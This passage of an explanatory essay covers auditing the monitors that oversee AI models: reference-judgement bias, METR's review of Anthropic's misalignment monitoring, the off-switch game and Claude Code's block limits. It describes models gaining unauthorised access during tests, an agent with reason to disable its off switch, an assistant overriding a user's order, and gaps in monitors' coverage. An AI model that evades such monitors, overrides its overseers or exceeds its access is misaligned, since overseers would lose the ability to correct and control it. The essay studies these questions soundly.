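All these measures depend on the reference judgement, which may also be wrong. In the re-review example, suppose the trusted reviewers mistakenly call 0.5% of sound outputs faulty. On average, they would report two faults among 400 passed outputs even if the overseer had missed none, and would estimate its sensitivity at 87% when it was really 100%.

It's better to have two people independently review the whole sample, or a random part of it, and then resolve their disagreements. Re-checking only the two apparent misses wouldn't catch faults the first reviewer overlooked.

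Seniority doesn't make someone a perfect reference. The statisticians Walter and Irwig warn that assuming a senior clinician always makes the right diagnosis biases the estimated error rates of everyone else. Similarly, Hui and Walter point out that computers appear to make more errors than they do if researchers treat a physician's diagnosis as correct.

Chen and colleagues had three clinically trained people independently score each sampled decision, and senior physicians settled the largest disagreements. None of them knew which AI system had made a decision or how the study's AI judge had scored it. They did know the patient's final diagnosis, which helped them spot risks but could also have made an early mistake look more obvious than it was. The AI judge also knew the diagnosis, so to limit hindsight bias, the researchers told it to assess each decision only on the evidence available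 at the time.

The AI judge and the clinicians differed most in their ratings of potential harm. An auditor who uses an AI judge to save time should therefore check its harm ratings against people's, even if they agree about most other things.

The best check on a reference judgement is a fact that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, such as a laboratory culture for tuberculosis or a real item that a tester carried through airport security. Where no such test exists, the auditor can at least report how often the reference reviewers disagree. If two reviewers disagree on 5% of passed outputs, an estimate that 0.5% of those outputs are faulty means little until the reviewers have worked out why they disagree.

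## Who may act on the finding that an overseer is unreliable

Once an audit shows that an overseer is unreliable, someone has to decide whether to loosen, replace or ignore it. The company that designed the overseer can change it, and an outside auditor can make its faults public. The model being corrected may also have evidence that its overseer is wrong, for example when a monitor blocks a command that the user plainly asked for. Letting the model act on that evidence is much riskier, because the model itself may be faulty.

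### What designers can miss

Designers are usually best placed to investigate, since they have the logs, the rules and often earlier versions. They can also repair what they find. But users complain about blocked requests and rarely notice a fault that got through, so designers may loosen a strict overseer quickly and take much longer to discover a lax one. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month classifier gap that it had not noticed earlier, and revised its view of chemical and biological risks as a result.

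Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes another gap, in the company's search for cases where Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. An AI-run search of about 141,000 transcripts led Anthropic to three incidents but missed some transcripts of tests with internet access. Anthropic noticed those transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, only while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

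### What METR concluded about Anthropic's monitoring

In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing goals their developers did not intend) was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

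Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. If the risk is low because models have limited capabilities, monitoring will matter more as they improve.

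Jurkovic and colleagues based their review entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could judge the company's account of its monitors but did not test the monitors themselves, so the review can't replace a measured miss rate. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, though it made no redactions.

Five days before METR published the review, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced different terms for future work. A METR team would get access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic gave up its veto over what the team publishes. Anthropic can still require redactions in certain categories, but METR may say publicly whether it considers them justified.

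Readers may still have to take much of an auditor's work on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was about the pace of research rather than monitoring. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but outsiders can't check how well the missing evidence supports those conclusions.

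SE Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it gives METR, whereas a bank can't dismiss its regulator. Giving up the veto partly addresses the concern about independence, but METR still can't order Anthropic to repair a monitor.

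### When a model should let itself be stopped

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) asks when an AI system would have reason to accept correction. In the game, an agent's only goal is to do what is best for a person, but it doesn't know exactly what that is, so it is uncertain about the value of an action it is considering. It can act without consulting the person, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the agent off. Switching off has a value of zero.

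Suppose the action is worth +1 with probability 0.8 and −2 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth

0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4

on average. If the agent waits, and the person judges the action correctly with probability q, a good action goes ahead with probability q and a bad one with probability 1 − q. Waiting is therefore worth

0.8 × q − 0.2 × 2 × (1 − q) = 1.2q − 0.4

This is more than 0.4 only if q is greater than two-thirds.

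| Person's accuracy (q) | Actions blocked | Share of blocks that are right | Value of waiting | Value of acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 20% | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 67% | 40% | 33% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 90% | 26% | 69% | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| 100% | 20% | 100% | 0.80 | 0.40 |

Waiting and acting break even when two out of three blocks are wrong, because a correct block avoids a loss of 2, while a wrong one gives up a gain of only 1.

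People may be better at recognising good actions than bad ones, or the reverse, so their two error rates can differ. Waiting for the person is better if the share of bad actions they block is more than twice the share of good actions they block. Even someone who caught only 13.6% of bad actions, as Anthropic's paid testers did, would be worth waiting for if they blocked fewer than 6.8% of good ones.

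The required accuracy also depends on how confident the agent is. If it thinks the action has a 95% chance of being good, waiting is better only if the person is right more than 90% of the time. At 99%, the threshold rises to about 98%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an agent with no doubt has reason to wait only for a person who never makes a mistake. They warn that an overconfident agent will be difficult to correct.

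They also derive a formula for the gain from waiting when the agent's beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve:

gain = variance of the agent's beliefs × responsiveness of the person − size of the expected value × chance of a correction

Responsiveness is how much more likely the person is to allow an action as its value rises. If corrections were random, responsiveness would be zero and only the loss would remain. Frequent corrections therefore give an agent a reason to stop waiting unless the corrections depend closely enough on the quality of its actions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any pattern of beliefs and human error, and shows that the best choice depends on only five statistics.

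Sometimes the person should not have the final say. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. Designers could make an agent defer more by making it less certain of its judgement, but an agent with too little confidence is ineffective. The game also assumes that the person's decision is the agent's only source of information. If the agent could learn the action's value another way, it might have an incentive to disable the switch, gather that information and decide for itself.

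### When obeying is better than guessing

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies an agent that has to infer a person's preferences from their orders. In each round, the person orders an action, sometimes by mistake, and the agent decides whether to obey. One kind of agent follows every order, while another estimates the person's preferences from all the orders so far and does what seems best given that estimate.

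If its assumptions are correct, the best version of an agent that learns a person's preferences from their orders does at least as well on average as an obedient agent, and better if the person makes mistakes. It obeys less as it learns, until it follows only the orders that are best. When the person makes more mistakes, the agent can eventually gain more by disobeying, but it takes longer to learn the person's preferences because the orders are less informative.

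This advantage can disappear if the agent's model of the person leaves something out. Suppose a travel assistant assumes that its user cares only about price and journey time, but the user also wants to avoid a particular airport. When the user orders a slower, more expensive flight, the assistant treats the order as a mistake and books the cheaper one. In simulations, agents whose models lacked relevant features disobeyed too often and sometimes did worse than an agent that always obeyed. Agents whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than the agent that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few.

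They also use the rate of obedience to detect missing features. The agent follows every order for a trial period, which lasts ten orders in their simulation. After each order, it estimates the person's preferences from that order alone and calculates which action it would have chosen based on that estimate. Its choice should nearly always match the order, even a mistaken one, because some set of preferences usually makes the order look best. If the two often differ, the agent's list of features is probably too short to explain what the person wants, and the agent should continue to obey. In the simulation, agents using this test did better than those without it when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

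Frequent disagreement here is evidence of a fault in the agent rather than in its overseer. But the test can detect only a certain kind of error, and only in an agent designed to serve the person. It might not help with a model whose training gave it a different goal, since such a model might have no reason to obey after failing the test.

### Why the model's verdict can't settle the matter

A model with faulty values would think many correct corrections were mistaken. Suppose a model expects 80% of its proposed actions to be good, as in the off-switch example, but only 20% are. Its overseer judges 90% of the proposed actions correctly and so blocks 74% of them. If the model keeps its 80% estimate, it can explain this block rate only by concluding that the overseer is right 10% of the time. In the game, a model that concludes this should stop waiting for approval. Each action it took without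 approval would lose 1.4 on average, whereas waiting would have gained slightly more than zero.

A good model with an overseer that really was right only 10% of the time would also have 74% of its actions blocked. The two models would have the same record and could make the same complaint. A third party could easily tell them apart by checking a few blocked actions, because about 97% of the blocks are right for the faulty model and about 3% for the good one.

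Always obeying a bad overseer also has drawbacks. In the off-switch example, waiting for a person who is right half the time loses half the value of acting. A model that adopts its overseer's mistaken judgements can lose even more, as the small Qwen model described earlier did under compulsory revision.

A model can comply with a correction without agreeing with it. If a monitor blocks a command, the model can choose not to run it and report why it thinks the block is a mistake. The agent in the off-switch game has a similar option, but it announces its action and waits before the person decides. If the model's report is right, the designers learn about a false alarm. If the report is wrong, the block has still prevented the damage, and the designers may learn something about the model's values.

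The report should probably go to someone other than the overseer that made the decision. Otherwise the model might argue its way past a correct block. Auditors could check whether they overturn a larger share of the blocks the model objects to than of other blocks. If they don't, the objections don't help find false alarms. Anthropic's *Risk Report* has a section for Claude's review of the company's risk assessment, which lets the model comment on the assessment without making the decision.

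Complying with an overseer's block works best when the block leaves things as they were. A self-driving car, for example, can't safely stop in fast traffic just because a toddler inside pressed a button. Designers need to decide in advance what the system should do in such cases, because the model could also be wrong that stopping is dangerous.

### Three blocks in a row

After three consecutive blocks, or twenty in a session, Claude Code stops the agent and hands control to a person, without deciding whether the agent or the monitor is at fault. Anthropic describes this as protection against a compromised or overeager agent that keeps pushing for something the user wouldn't want. But the person who takes over can also discover that the monitor has misunderstood the request.

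If the monitor's errors were independent, its 0.4% false-alarm rate would mean about a one in 16 million chance of wrongly blocking three given harmless actions. The errors probably aren't independent, since agents often repeat similar commands. Three consecutive blocks therefore suggest that either the agent keeps attempting something dangerous or the monitor keeps misclassifying the same request. A person can look at the request to find out which.

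The limit of twenty is less informative in very long sessions, because the monitor would raise an average of twenty false alarms over 5,000 harmless checked actions. Neither limit helps with a monitor that blocks too little, since missed actions don't count towards them.

If Claude Code is running without a user interface, it has nobody to ask, so it ends the process. That prevents further damage, but a false alarm can leave the user's job unfinished, and someone has to examine the record afterwards to learn whether the monitor was wrong.

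A user who finds that the monitor was wrong can correct some of its settings. For example, if the monitor blocks uploads to a company's own server because it initially trusts only the code repository in use, the user can add the server to the list of trusted places. But only Anthropic can change the monitor's fixed instructions for deciding what a user has authorised, so Anthropic asks users to report the monitor's mistakes.
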